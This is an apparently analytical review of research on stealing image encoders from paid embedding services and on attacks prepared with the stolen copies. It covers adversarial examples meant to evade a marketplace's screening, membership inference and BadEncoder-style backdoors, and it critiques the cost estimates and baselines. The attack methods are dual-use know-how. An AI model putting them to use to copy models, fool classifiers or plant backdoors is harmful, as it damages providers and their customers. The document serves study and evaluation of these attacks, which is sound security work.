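Liu and colleagues compare the 53.9 hours they needed to copy CLIP on one graphics processor with 255,744 processor-hours for training CLIP, a ratio of about 4,700. The true ratio is probably far smaller, because the two figures seem to belong to different networks. OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP says its largest ResNet trained for 18 days on 592 processors, which comes to 255,744 processor-hours. Liu and colleagues describe their target as a modified ResNet-50 that accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, which matches the smallest ResNet in OpenAI's paper. The largest needs roughly 64 times as much computing as an ordinary ResNet-50, so training the encoder they copied would have taken something like 4,000 processor-hours, about 74 times as many as copying it.

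The figure for Google's encoder may instead be too low. Liu and colleagues give 192 hours on Google's TPU chips, against 30.4 hours for the theft. Chen and colleagues needed 1.5 hours on 128 cores for 100 passes over ImageNet, which is also 192 core-hours. If the encoder that Google released was trained for the 1,000 passes behind its headline results, the total would be closer to 1,920 core-hours. A TPU core and a graphics processor also do different amounts of work in an hour, so neither ratio is exact.

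Liu and colleagues used the same type of processor to train their own target encoders and to steal them, so these targets give the cleanest comparison of computing time. Training an encoder with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 took 12.5 hours, and stealing it took about seven minutes. Most of the saving comes from needing 200 times fewer image passes: the target was trained on 50,000 images 1,000 times, and the surrogate on 2,500 images 100 times. The surrogate needs less training because each stored embedding specifies exactly where an image belongs, whereas SimCLR has to learn this by comparing images with one another.

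### The estimate of $11.83 for Cont-Steal

Sha and colleagues compare the cost of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the cost of stealing it. Training it with SimCLR takes 20.01 hours on an A100 and costs $58.68. Stealing it with Cont-Steal takes 0.62 hours and costs $11.83, of which $1.83 is for GPU time and $10 is for queries. They price queries at $1 per thousand, based on Amazon's Rekognition, which is an image analysis service rather than an embedding service.

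The published version of Cont-Steal queries the target again on every pass through the images, so 10,000 images and the usual 100 passes would require a million queries. At $1 per 1,000 queries, these would cost $1,000, compared with $10 for a single pass. The whole theft would cost $1,001.83, about 17 times as much as training the encoder legitimately.

Under this algorithm and at this price, stealing is cheaper than training only if the attacker makes fewer than about 56,850 queries, or 568 images over 100 passes. An attacker could use fewer images and passes, but the copy would be worse. In a separate test, agreement was 0.812 with all the surrogate images and 100 passes, and 0.675 with a tenth of the images and 50 passes.

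The estimate could be right for a version of the attack that reuses stored embeddings. Lower query prices would also make the full attack cheaper than training. At three cents per thousand, a million queries would cost $30 and the full attack about $32.

Still, $58.68 is little reason to steal an encoder. Nobody sells access to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and anyone can download the images. The calculation leaves out what a provider spends on data and failed experiments, which is the cost that matters to a real thief.

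### Training on the attacker's own images

An attacker who has collected a surrogate dataset could train an encoder on it without querying the target. Liu and colleagues tested this with SimCLR, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 as the target and traffic signs as the downstream task.

| Images | Own encoder, no queries | StolenEncoder | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 66.42% | 77.73% | 80.67% |
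| 2,500 | 71.40% | 79.17% | 80.67% |

Stealing won both times. With 2,500 images, however, the attacker's own encoder already had 89% of the target's accuracy, so the 98% that StolenEncoder kept is less of an achievement than it sounds. A fairer measure subtracts what the attacker could have had anyway. If $a$ is the target's accuracy, $b$ the surrogate's, and $c$ that of the best encoder the attacker can get without queries, then the theft captures

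$$R = \frac{b - c}{a - c}$$

of the target's advantage. This comes to 79% with 1,500 images and 84% with 2,500. The queries for the larger attack would have cost $8 at Clarifai's price, so by this measure it was still a bargain. But the gain over the attacker's own encoder shrank from 11.3 points to 7.8 as the dataset grew, and a thief with many more images might gain little.

Liu and colleagues didn't run this baseline for the attack on CLIP, but another of their experiments comes close. They trained one of their other target encoders, a SimCLR model, on 105,000 STL10 images. The attack on CLIP used 113,000 STL10 images, so the attacker could have trained nearly the same SimCLR encoder from the images they already had.

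| Task | CLIP | Copy of CLIP, 113,000 queries | SimCLR on STL10, no queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.66% | 96.56% | 97.63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.37% | 84.75% | 89.98% |
| SVHN | 70.87% | 71.27% | 56.97% |
| GTSRB | 80.46% | 74.50% | 74.97% |

The encoder trained on STL10 without queries beat the stolen copy of CLIP on three of the four tasks, and it took 26 hours to train, while the theft took 54. Training it with MoCo instead of SimCLR raised its accuracy on traffic signs to 80.36%, practically the same as CLIP's. The comparison with the stolen copy is rough because the STL10 encoder worked on 32-by-32-pixel images and the copy on larger ones. The copy of Google's encoder beat the STL10 encoder on three tasks, though by only one or two points on the two other than SVHN, and nearly tied with it on Fashion-MNIST.

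A surrogate can do well on these four tasks without copying most of what CLIP learned, because the tasks don't require it. The results therefore don't mean that 105,000 photographs can replace the 400 million that CLIP learned from. CLIP can also match pictures with written descriptions, and none of these classification tests measures whether a copy of its image encoder could still do that.

### Free public encoders

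The attacker could also download a public encoder. Liu and colleagues concede that stealing Google's encoder or CLIP has no practical relevance, since both are public. They used these two as stand-ins for large encoders that companies might keep private in future, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-3 after releasing its predecessors. That is a reasonable way to test an attack, but an attacker facing a private encoder could still use a public one instead.

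The theft from Clarifai, the only one from a paid service in these papers, gave the attacker a worse encoder than it could have downloaded for free. By the team's own figures, Google's free encoder and CLIP both beat Clarifai on all four tasks. On traffic signs, CLIP scored 80.46%, Clarifai 61.00% and the stolen copy of Clarifai 58.16%. Even the encoder trained on 2,500 images, with no queries, reached 71.40%. Here $c$ is larger than $a$, so there was no advantage to steal. Clarifai's encoder may well have been better on the ordinary photographs its customers sent, but the experiment didn't test that.

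Public encoders have improved greatly since then. In February 2025 Google released SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, maps images and text into a shared space. Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025. It suits image-only tasks, and its largest version was trained on about 1.7 billion images without labels or captions. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding, released in January 2026, takes text, images and video, which make up much of what Amazon's and Google's paid services accept. The stealing experiments of 2022 to 2024 came too early to use any of these models as a baseline. New experiments should do so, because an attacker gains nothing by stealing if the surrogate performs worse than a free encoder on the attacker's task, however closely it matches its target.

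Theft makes most sense when the provider has data that no public encoder was trained on, such as a hospital group's scans or a manufacturer's archive of defects, because the target could then be much better than any free encoder. There is little evidence for this case, though, since the published targets were trained mostly on everyday pictures. The results on birds and dishes also suggest that fine distinctions are hard to copy, and specialised images may be harder for the attacker to collect.

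Another reason to steal an encoder is compatibility. Suppose someone has obtained a million embeddings from a provider's encoder but not the photographs behind them. To search that collection with a new photograph, they need an encoder that produces compatible embeddings. A free encoder wouldn't work, however good it is, because it arranges embeddings differently. If they had the original photographs, they could embed them all again with the free encoder. The accuracy figures can't show whether a surrogate would work for this search, because they come from a classifier newly trained on the surrogate's embeddings, which adapts to any rotation relative to the provider's.

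An attacker might also combine the two approaches by starting the surrogate from a strong public encoder, as BESA allows. The public encoder's score before any queries would then be $c$. If the public encoder scored 85%, the target 88% and the surrogate 87% after the theft, the surrogate would have 99% of the target's accuracy, but the theft would have added only two percentage points.

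## What reconnaissance achieves: attacks prepared on the surrogate

Attackers with a surrogate can compute its gradients and test an attack on it as often as they like without sending the provider anything. Estimating the target's gradient one colour value at a time would take 3,073 queries for a single 32-by-32-pixel picture, while Liu and colleagues copied a whole encoder for pictures of that size with 2,500. Other ways of estimating a gradient need fewer queries, but they also involve sending many near-copies of one picture, which a provider could notice.

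Sha and colleagues give the lower risk of detection as a reason to build a surrogate, although the copying itself still has to go unnoticed. They suggest using the surrogate to craft adversarial examples, infer sensitive facts about the training data and mount backdoor attacks, but they tested only adversarial examples.

### Fooling a customer through the provider's encoder

The victim of an adversarial example is usually a customer of the provider. Suppose an online marketplace uses an encoder service to screen photographs for banned goods. A seller who knows which encoder the marketplace uses, but has never seen its classifier, wants a photograph $x$ of a banned item to pass. The seller can look for a change $\delta$ that alters no colour value by more than a small limit $\epsilon$ but moves the surrogate's embedding $f_s(x+\delta)$ as far as possible from $f_s(x)$. If the target's embedding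 moves too, the marketplace's classifier receives a vector unlike that of the original photograph and may well give the wrong answer.

Researchers call such pictures downstream-agnostic adversarial examples, because the attacker doesn't need to know the downstream task. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* that two attacks on public encoders, PAP (2022) and AdvEncoder (2023), already worked without the pre-training or downstream data. These attacks only had to cause an error of any kind, but the seller would prefer a particular one, such as having the item classified as a teapot.

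Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, showed how to do this. The attacker picks a "threat image" $x_t$, here a photograph of a teapot, and looks for a change that makes

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x_t) \rVert$$

as small as possible, where $f$ is an encoder whose weights the attacker has. Any classifier that recognises the teapot should then label the altered picture a teapot too. The team trained a second network, a generator, to produce a suitable change for each picture, with a penalty for visible alterations. One fixed change for all pictures did much worse. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, it sent 34.94% of pictures to the chosen class on average, against 99.98% for the generator.

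They tested ten encoders, all ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. When CIFAR-10 was both the attacker's dataset and the customer's task, practically every altered picture was assigned to the chosen class. When the customer's task was Animals-10, a set of animal photographs, the average success rate fell to 60.83%, with individual encoders ranging from 21.20% to 98.25%. The attack also worked on a version of CLIP and on image search, where the customer compares embeddings without a classifier.

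The damage can spread because customers share an encoder. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies encoders for brain-wave recordings, calls this a shared upstream risk because many separately built systems can inherit the same weakness from one public encoder. The same risk applies to an encoder service, except that the attacker must first obtain a substitute for the hidden encoder.

A customer of such a service also has fewer defences than someone who downloads an encoder and can retrain it on adversarial examples. In their defence paper, Lei and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind, Gen-AF, that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.99% to 68.69%. The customer can't retrain the service's encoder, so it has to rely on the provider or add a second encoder of its own.

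### The Cont-Steal experiment

All the attacks just described start from an encoder's weights. Sha and colleagues tested whether the weights of a stolen copy can be used instead. Their target was an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, followed by a linear classifier for the ten classes of STL10. They copied the encoder with Cont-Steal, using STL10 images as the surrogate dataset. They then made adversarial examples on the surrogate and gave them to the target classifier.

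They used three standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss of the model on which the attacker prepares the example. The sign says whether raising a colour value would raise the loss, and the method changes each value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does much the same, usually from a random starting point near the picture.

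As a baseline, Sha and colleagues made adversarial examples using an ordinary ResNet-18 that was trained on SVHN's house numbers and had no connection to the target. The table gives classification accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Method | Target, examples from the surrogate | Target, examples from the SVHN network | Surrogate, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.131 | 0.194 | 0.097 |
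| BIM | 0.192 | 0.235 | 0.054 |
| PGD | 0.203 | 0.246 | 0.092 |

Adversarial examples made on the surrogate also work against the target. In all three tests, they leave the target's accuracy not far above 0.1, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Sha and colleagues conclude that stealing an encoder can be a valid step toward more effective attacks.

But the SVHN network does nearly as well. Its examples leave the target's accuracy 0.043 to 0.063 higher than the surrogate's do. Elsewhere in the paper, Sha and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.734 on unaltered pictures for the same combination of encoder and task. If that figure applies here, an attacker could have used the SVHN network to do 90% to 92% of the damage that the stolen copy did, without querying the provider.

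The gap of 0.043 is probably not sampling error. STL10 has 8,000 test pictures, so if Sha and colleagues used them all, the gap amounts to about 344 more misclassified pictures. They report only one surrogate and one SVHN network, so it is less clear how much the gap would vary with others.

A network that has only learned to read house numbers is a weak baseline for an attack on a classifier of animals and vehicles. Attacks prepared on it still did so much harm that the changes were probably large enough to disrupt almost any classifier. Sha and colleagues don't give the value of $\epsilon$ in their account of the experiment, and they didn't test random noise of the same size. FGSM is the crudest of the three methods, yet it hurt the target most. It changes nearly every colour value by the full $\epsilon$, whereas BIM and PGD can fit their changes more closely to peculiarities of the surrogate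 that the target may not share. Some of FGSM's success may therefore be due to plain noise.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Measuring the surrogate's accuracy on STL10 requires a classifier on top of it, so Sha and colleagues apparently had labelled pictures from the customer's own task. The seller in the marketplace example might not have any such pictures.

### Comparing the surrogate with a public encoder

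A more realistic alternative to stealing is to download an encoder trained in a similar way. Sha and colleagues didn't try this, but Lei and colleagues ran a comparable experiment for a different purpose. They trained their generator on one encoder and tested the altered pictures on eight others, without copying any of them. Unlike theirs, the averages below leave out the encoder used to train the generator.

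| Generator trained on | Success against the SimCLR encoder | Average over the eight other encoders | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | (same encoder) | 80.6% | 19.6% |
| SupCon | 84.8% | 76.2% | 54.5% |
| MoCo v2+ | 79.8% | 79.1% | 42.5% |
| SwAV | 93.3% | 56.4% | 3.6% |

Success here means that the classifier chose the attacker's class, which is harder than causing just any error. The SimCLR encoder is also the kind of target Sha and colleagues attacked, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. If 79.8% of the pictures go to one of ten equally common classes, the classifier can be right on at most about 30% of them, namely the other 20.2% plus the pictures that really belong to that class. The limit is about 25% for SupCon and 17% for SwAV. So attacks prepared on unrelated encoders reduced this kind of target's accuracy to roughly the same level as attacks prepared on the stolen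 surrogate, and possibly lower.

The two experiments used different downstream tasks and possibly different sizes of change, so they can't show which source is better. Lei and colleagues also favoured the public encoder by using the same architecture and pre-training dataset for all their encoders. If a provider used private photographs and an unknown architecture, an attacker wouldn't find such a similar encoder to download and might gain more from stealing.

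A proper test would use the same target, task and $\epsilon$ throughout and compare examples from five sources: random noise, a public encoder, an encoder the attacker trained on the surrogate dataset without queries, the stolen surrogate and the target's own weights. The encoder trained without queries is the most important comparison, because the theft helps only if examples from the stolen surrogate do more harm than examples from that encoder.

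### How faithful the copy has to be

For the targeted attack, it is possible to write down what the surrogate has to get right. Let $x'$ be the altered picture and $x_t$ the threat image, and suppose that the attacker has corrected any rotation between the two encoders' embeddings. Then

$$\lVert f_t(x') - f_t(x_t) \rVert \le \lVert f_t(x') - f_s(x') \rVert + \lVert f_s(x') - f_s(x_t) \rVert + \lVert f_s(x_t) - f_t(x_t) \rVert$$

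The left side is the distance on the target, which the attacker wants to be small. The middle term on the right is the distance on the surrogate, which the attacker can reduce without queries. The last term is the copying error on the threat image, an ordinary photograph that the attacker can choose from the surrogate dataset. That leaves the first term, the copying error on the altered picture.

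The usual training does not keep this error small, because the surrogate has learned from photographs and their crops, flips and colour changes, not from adversarial changes. The search for $x'$ also tends to find pictures to which the surrogate responds unusually strongly, and some of those responses will be the surrogate's own mistakes. An attacker could send some altered pictures to the target and train the surrogate on the outputs, but that uses up queries and makes the attack easier to notice.

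Agreement on a normal test set, the share of pictures that both classifiers label alike, is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer. Lei and colleagues found that pictures prepared on the SwAV encoder succeeded 93.3% of the time against SimCLR but only 3.6% of the time against VIbCReg, another self-supervised method. Their defence paper lists baseline accuracies on CIFAR-10 for encoders trained by the same methods on the same dataset: 92.29% for SwAV, 93.56% for SimCLR and 92.39% for VIbCReg. If these are the same encoders, or similar ones, SwAV must agree with each of the other two on at least about 85% of ordinary pictures, yet the attack transferred well to only one of them.

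The SVHN network, by contrast, had learned digits and had no basis for agreeing with the target about animals, yet its adversarial examples lowered the target's accuracy most of the way to chance. A surrogate seems to need almost no fidelity to cause just any error with a large change to the image, but causing a chosen error depends on similarities between the networks that agreement doesn't measure.

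Jagielski and colleagues found a related gap with classifiers, whose copies agreed with one another far less often on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. Nobody has published a level of agreement above which attacks on an encoder reliably transfer, and these results suggest that no single threshold exists. An attacker would learn more by using the surrogate to alter a few dozen images, sending them to the target and measuring how far its embeddings move.

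### Membership inference

By testing whether a particular picture was in the pre-training dataset, membership inference could reveal that a provider used someone's private or copyrighted photographs. EncoderMI, an attack published in 2021, exploits a side effect of contrastive learning. Training rewards the encoder for giving similar embeddings to different views of the same training picture, and an encoder that has overfitted does this better for pictures it has seen. The attacker makes $n$ views of a picture $x$ and measures how close their embeddings are, for example by the average similarity

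$$m(x) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_t(x^{(i)}), f_t(x^{(j)})\big)$$

A high value suggests that the picture was in the training data. To choose a threshold, the attacker trains a separate encoder on their own pictures and compares its values for pictures inside and outside that training set.

This attack needs only black-box access to the target, so it doesn't require a surrogate. Checking 1,000 pictures with ten views each takes 10,000 queries, which cost about 30 cents at three cents per thousand. Running the same test on a stolen encoder has only been proposed. Sha and colleagues mention inferring facts about the training data as a use for the surrogate, but they didn't test it.

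There are good reasons to doubt that membership inference would work through the surrogate. Suppose the target's embeddings of different views of a picture have an average similarity of 0.95 if the picture was in its training set and 0.90 if it wasn't. The surrogate would have to reproduce that 0.05 difference on pictures the attacker never sent to the target. The stored embeddings don't directly show which other pictures the provider used for training.

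Training the surrogate can also create a false signal in the membership test. StolenEncoder and RDA both train the surrogate to give nearly the same embedding to different views of each of the attacker's own pictures. The test might then identify pictures from the surrogate dataset, which the attacker already knows, instead of pictures from the provider's dataset.

If a suspect picture is in the surrogate dataset, the surrogate may have learned something about how the target treats it. But the attacker has already sent that picture to the provider, and could get a more direct answer by sending nine more views of it. The surrogate would mainly help an attacker who had lost access to the service, or who thought of new suspect pictures after the provider had replaced the encoder.

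Agreement on labels is a poor guide here too. Jagielski and colleagues note that membership inference benefits from a copy that closely reproduces the target's confidence, but two classifiers can choose the same class with very different confidence. The equivalent for an encoder would be reproducing small differences in similarity between views. A surrogate could miss all of these differences and still agree closely with the target on every downstream task.

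Jagielski and colleagues also mention inspecting a copied model's internal representations for attributes its designers never meant it to learn. For example, a classifier might encode a person's age while predicting something else. An attacker can do much of this to an encoder service without a copy, because the embeddings it returns are internal representations of the kind a classifier service would not normally return. A surrogate's inner layers are less useful, since training matches only the final embeddings and the earlier layers can differ from the target's.

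### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square. The model behaves normally on other pictures. BadEncoder (2022) puts such a rule into an image encoder. The attacker starts with a clean encoder and adjusts its weights so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a reference picture, say of a stop sign, while the embeddings of other pictures change little. A classifier that a customer later builds on the encoder labels any picture with the trigger as a stop sign.

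A backdoor attack has a similar aim to the threat image, but the attacker changes the encoder instead of altering each picture. That requires control over the encoder the victim uses, which neither black-box access to a provider's service nor a stolen copy gives. The attacker can put a backdoor into the surrogate, but the marketplace will go on using the clean target.

A stolen encoder could still help an attacker who wants to spread a backdoor. The attacker could copy a well-regarded encoder, add the trigger and offer the result as a free download or a cheaper service, and the victims would be the people who adopt it. The surrogate has to perform well enough to attract users, which makes this plan closer to theft than to reconnaissance. Agreement with the target matters only if the attacker wants the copy to work with customers' existing classifiers. If a good public encoder is available,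 the attacker wouldn't need to steal one, since the backdoor could go into that instead.

Sha and colleagues list backdoor attacks among the uses of a surrogate but didn't carry one out. They did test whether a backdoor passes from a target encoder to its surrogate, by putting a BadEncoder trigger into the target as a watermark and then stealing it. The trigger mostly failed to carry over, though part of its effect survived on SVHN.

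This is to be expected if the attacker's pictures don't contain the trigger, because the hidden behaviour then never appears in the target's answers and the surrogate can't learn it. The result also strengthens the doubt about membership inference. A trigger changes the embedding drastically, yet its effect mostly disappears in copying, so the much fainter traces of individual training pictures are even less likely to survive.

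## What the attacker knows about the training data

To copy an encoder, an attacker has to collect images to send to it. The provider's pre-training images seem the best choice, since the encoder learned from them, but the provider can keep them secret. Several groups have measured how much worse the copy is when the attacker has to use other images.

### Levels of knowledge

Together, the papers describe four levels of knowledge. An attacker with the most knowledge has some or all of the pre-training images. One with slightly less has other images from the same distribution, meaning they were collected from the same source in the same way, like the training and test sets of a benchmark. An attacker at the third level knows only the categories in the pre-training dataset, such as cats and trucks, and collects their own pictures of them. At the fourth level, the attacker knows nothing about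 the data.

No single paper tests all four cases. Liu and colleagues consider a subset of the pre-training images, new images from the same distribution, and images from a different one. In the first version of the Cont-Steal paper, Sha and colleagues considered three cases: the same data, the same categories, and no information. They dropped the second case, in which the attacker knows the categories, from the final version. Wu and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker knows nothing about the pre-training dataset.

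We can usually assume that an attacker doesn't know what data a commercial encoder was pre-trained on. Clarifai, for instance, didn't disclose its dataset. But the attacker can still guess a good deal about the data because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a provider may gather its training images from the public internet, where the attacker can gather images too. Someone who downloads a hundred thousand everyday photographs may then, without knowing it, have roughly the same distribution of images as the provider, and perhaps a few of the actual training images.

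The assumption that the attacker knows the categories is more reasonable for a benchmark with ten classes than for a general encoder, whose provider may never have listed any classes. It would also be reasonable for a specialist service, because a provider that advertises an encoder for chest X-rays has told the attacker which images to collect.

### Tests with similar pictures

Liu and colleagues attacked encoders they had trained on CIFAR-10, on Food101 (photographs of dishes) and on STL10. The attacker's pictures came from the target's training set, from the same benchmark's test set, or from ImageNet. In every case, they measured downstream accuracy on traffic signs.

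| Target trained on | Target's accuracy | Copy, subset of training images | Copy, same distribution | Copy, ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.67% | 78.81% | 78.84% | 79.43% |
| Food101 | 79.69% | 78.20% | 77.95% | 78.12% |

For the STL10 encoder, ImageNet pictures gave 74.57% and pictures from STL10's test set gave 73.81%. All of these gaps are too small to mean much. The traffic-sign test has 12,630 pictures, so sampling alone can easily change the difference between two copies by half a point.

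Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacker doesn't need to know the distribution of the training data. But traffic signs are a weak test of this, since the attacker could reach 71.40% on them without any queries. They are also a poor test for the Food101 encoder, which presumably represents food better than signs. A copy made with ImageNet pictures could have lost much of that ability without doing any worse on traffic signs. Testing the copies on pictures of food would have shown whether this happened.

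Dziedzic and colleagues used more downstream tasks. They attacked the public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, sending it 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set, ImageNet's test set, or CIFAR-10. The surrogates in this table were all trained with the InfoNCE loss.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training images | 65.2% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 88.5% |
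| ImageNet test images | 64.0% | 35.3% | 60.4% | 63.7% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 61.8% | 32.9% | 56.8% | 51.5% | 82.1% |

The surrogates average 63.2% with images the target was trained on and 62.4% with ImageNet images it was not trained on, so having the exact pre-training images adds less than a point. Using CIFAR-10 instead lowers the average to 57.0%, with the largest drop on house numbers. A different distribution therefore does reduce performance here, but by far less than the gap between any of these surrogates and the target on the harder tasks.

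The first version of the Cont-Steal paper has the only results for an attacker who knows just the categories in the training data. Sha and colleagues collected 54,778 web pictures of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used them in the conventional attack on an encoder trained on that dataset. Agreement was 0.434, compared with 0.439 with CIFAR-100 itself.

They also collected about 12,000 web pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes and sent them to a target trained with SimSiam. Agreement was 0.545 when the attack used embeddings, 0.549 with probabilities and 0.507 with labels, so the usual advantage of embeddings almost disappeared. But the embeddings still held more information than this attack extracted. With the same web pictures and a SimCLR target, Cont-Steal raised agreement by 0.214 over the conventional attack.

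### How different the "different" datasets are

The best-known claim about data knowledge comes from the final version of the Cont-Steal paper by Sha and colleagues. Against a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, Cont-Steal reached an agreement of 0.832 using STL10 images as its surrogate dataset, while the conventional attack reached only 0.781 using the target's own training images. Sha and colleagues take this as a sign that Cont-Steal performs well regardless of the surrogate dataset's distribution.

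The comparison changes both the method and the data, so it mainly shows that Cont-Steal is the better method. STL10 also has more training pictures than CIFAR-10 (105,000 versus 50,000). If Sha and colleagues used all of them, the attacker who was meant to know less had about twice as many pictures.

STL10 is also a very mild example of unfamiliar data, because it has the same classes as CIFAR-10 except that monkeys replace frogs. But Sha and colleagues called it "completely different from the target dataset" in the first version of their paper. Several other attacks paired datasets that are even more closely related. STL10's photographs come from ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet pictures at reduced size.

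| Attack | Target trained on | Queries from | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cont-Steal | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | Nine of ten classes in common |
| StolenEncoder | STL10 | ImageNet | STL10's pictures came from ImageNet |
| StolenEncoder | ImageNet (Google's encoder) | STL10 | STL10's pictures came from ImageNet |
| RDA | ImageNet (Google's encoder) | Tiny ImageNet | Queries selected from the target's own dataset |

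Liu and colleagues attacked Google's encoder with STL10 to avoid using ImageNet, on which Google had trained it. But the pictures in the two datasets have the same original source, and some may be identical. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't know the pre-training dataset, yet they attack Google's encoder with pictures from ImageNet. The specific images probably didn't inflate their result much, since they made little difference in Dziedzic and colleagues' experiments, but the attacker did have the right distribution.

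The papers disagree on when an attacker's images count as different from the encoder's training data. Liu and colleagues use ImageNet pictures against a CIFAR-10 encoder as their example of a different distribution, while Dziedzic and colleagues use CIFAR-10 pictures against an ImageNet encoder and call them "similar to the victim's training set". "Similar" seems the better word, since both datasets consist largely of photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects.

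One early result also suggests that the content of the pictures isn't the only thing that matters. In the first version of the Cont-Steal paper, a surrogate trained on labels with STL10 pictures reached an agreement of only 0.152, hardly better than guessing. That is far too low for a dataset with nine of the right ten classes, especially as web pictures of the same kinds of things gave 0.507 against another target. Something else, perhaps the resizing of STL10's larger pictures or a poor training run, probably explains most of the shortfall, so 0.152 is not a reliable measure of the effect of not knowing the training data.

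### House numbers and clothes

Pictures of house numbers (SVHN) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST) are a harder test because they contain no animals or vehicles. Sha and colleagues tried both with Cont-Steal. The table gives agreement on STL10 for the BYOL encoder and on CIFAR-10 for the three encoders available online.

| Target | CIFAR-10 queries | STL10 queries | SVHN queries | Fashion-MNIST queries |
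|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL encoder | 0.844 | 0.817 | 0.655 | 0.647 |
| ViT | 0.967 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.696 |
| CLIP | 0.889 | 0.905 | 0.893 | 0.598 |
| MAE | 0.712 | 0.624 | 0.548 | 0.501 |

The paper gives the BYOL encoder's training set as CIFAR-10 in one place and STL10 in another, but images of house numbers and clothes are unlike both datasets. Attacking with either kind of image lowers agreement by about 0.16 to 0.20. Replacing CIFAR-10 with STL10 lowers agreement by at most 0.09 in any row, and for CLIP it raises agreement slightly. Fashion-MNIST gives poor results against all four targets.

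House numbers work surprisingly well against ViT and CLIP. The ViT classifier is 89.6% accurate, so a surrogate that agrees with it on 94.4% of the test pictures must be at least 84.0% accurate, even though it has supposedly learned about pictures only from house numbers. The conventional attack reached only 58.7% agreement with the same queries. If the surrogate started from pre-trained weights, it could have handled animals and vehicles before the attack began, which would make the result much less surprising. Against BYOL and MAE, house numbers did nearly as badly as clothes, which is easier to believe.

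Dziedzic and colleagues used InfoNCE to copy a CIFAR-10 encoder with queries from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The copy reached 59.3% on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 queries and 71.8% after 50,000, against 79.0% for the target. An encoder they trained on SVHN without a target reached 57.5%, which gives a baseline for how much the attacker learned from the queries.

After 10,000 queries, the surrogate was hardly better than an encoder trained only on house numbers (SVHN), but after 50,000 it was 14.3 points better. The target was 21.5 points better than the SVHN encoder, so the attack gained about two-thirds of the target's advantage without any pictures of animals or vehicles. This estimate is rough because the SVHN encoder may have had a different architecture from the surrogate, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

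House numbers were still an inefficient choice. On STL10, 50,000 queries with house numbers gave 57.6%, while 9,000 with CIFAR-10 pictures gave 64.6%.

### Why ignorance often costs little

The target applies the same function $f_t$ to every image, whether it shows a cat or a house number, so the embedding it returns is correct even for an image unlike its training data. But such queries only show how $f_t$ behaves on those unfamiliar images, not on the images where the attacker's copy needs to match it.

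A short calculation shows when this matters. Let $e(x) = \lVert f_s(x) - f_t(x) \rVert^2$ be the surrogate's error on a picture $x$. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of that picture in the distribution from which the attacker draws queries, and $p(x)$ its probability in the downstream task. If every picture that can occur in the task can also occur among the queries, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[e(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, e(x)\right] \le W\, \mathbb{E}_{q}[e(x)]$$

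where $W$ is the largest value of $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose animals make up 50% of the task and 5% of the queries, and the mix of animals is the same in both. Then $W$ is 10, and the average error on the task is at most ten times the average error on new pictures like the queries. The pre-training dataset doesn't appear in the formula at all. What counts is whether the queries cover the pictures on which the attacker will use the copy.

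This explains why ImageNet photographs work so well on everyday tasks. Their variety keeps $W$ fairly small for almost any ordinary photograph. House numbers don't cover animals, so the bound no longer applies. The attack then depends on how well the surrogate generalises from what house numbers and animals have in common. The results with 50,000 house numbers suggest it can generalise quite far, but slowly.

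Fashion-MNIST has a gap that no amount of generalising can fill. Its pictures are grey, so every pixel has the same value $v$ for red, green and blue. A unit in the first layer of a network multiplies these by three weights and adds them up:

$$w_r v + w_g v + w_b v = (w_r + w_g + w_b)\, v$$

Grey queries therefore reveal only the sum of the three weights, not how strongly the target responds to each colour. A surrogate that treats a red car and a grey one alike may fit all the stored embeddings perfectly. The attacker could fix this by tinting the pictures before sending them. But colour can't fully explain the poor results, because colourful pictures of house numbers did no better against the BYOL encoder.

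### Choosing pictures for the attacker's own task

If coverage of the downstream task matters most, an attacker who wants to classify traffic signs should presumably query with pictures of traffic signs. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this by using RDA to copy an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, querying it with 2,500 pictures from each of four sources.

| Queries from | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on traffic signs | Accuracy on SVHN |
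|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.33% | 59.34% | 75.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.39% | 62.75% | 73.74% |
| Traffic signs | 68.54% | 54.84% | 73.70% |
| SVHN | 63.63% | 42.00% | 68.78% |

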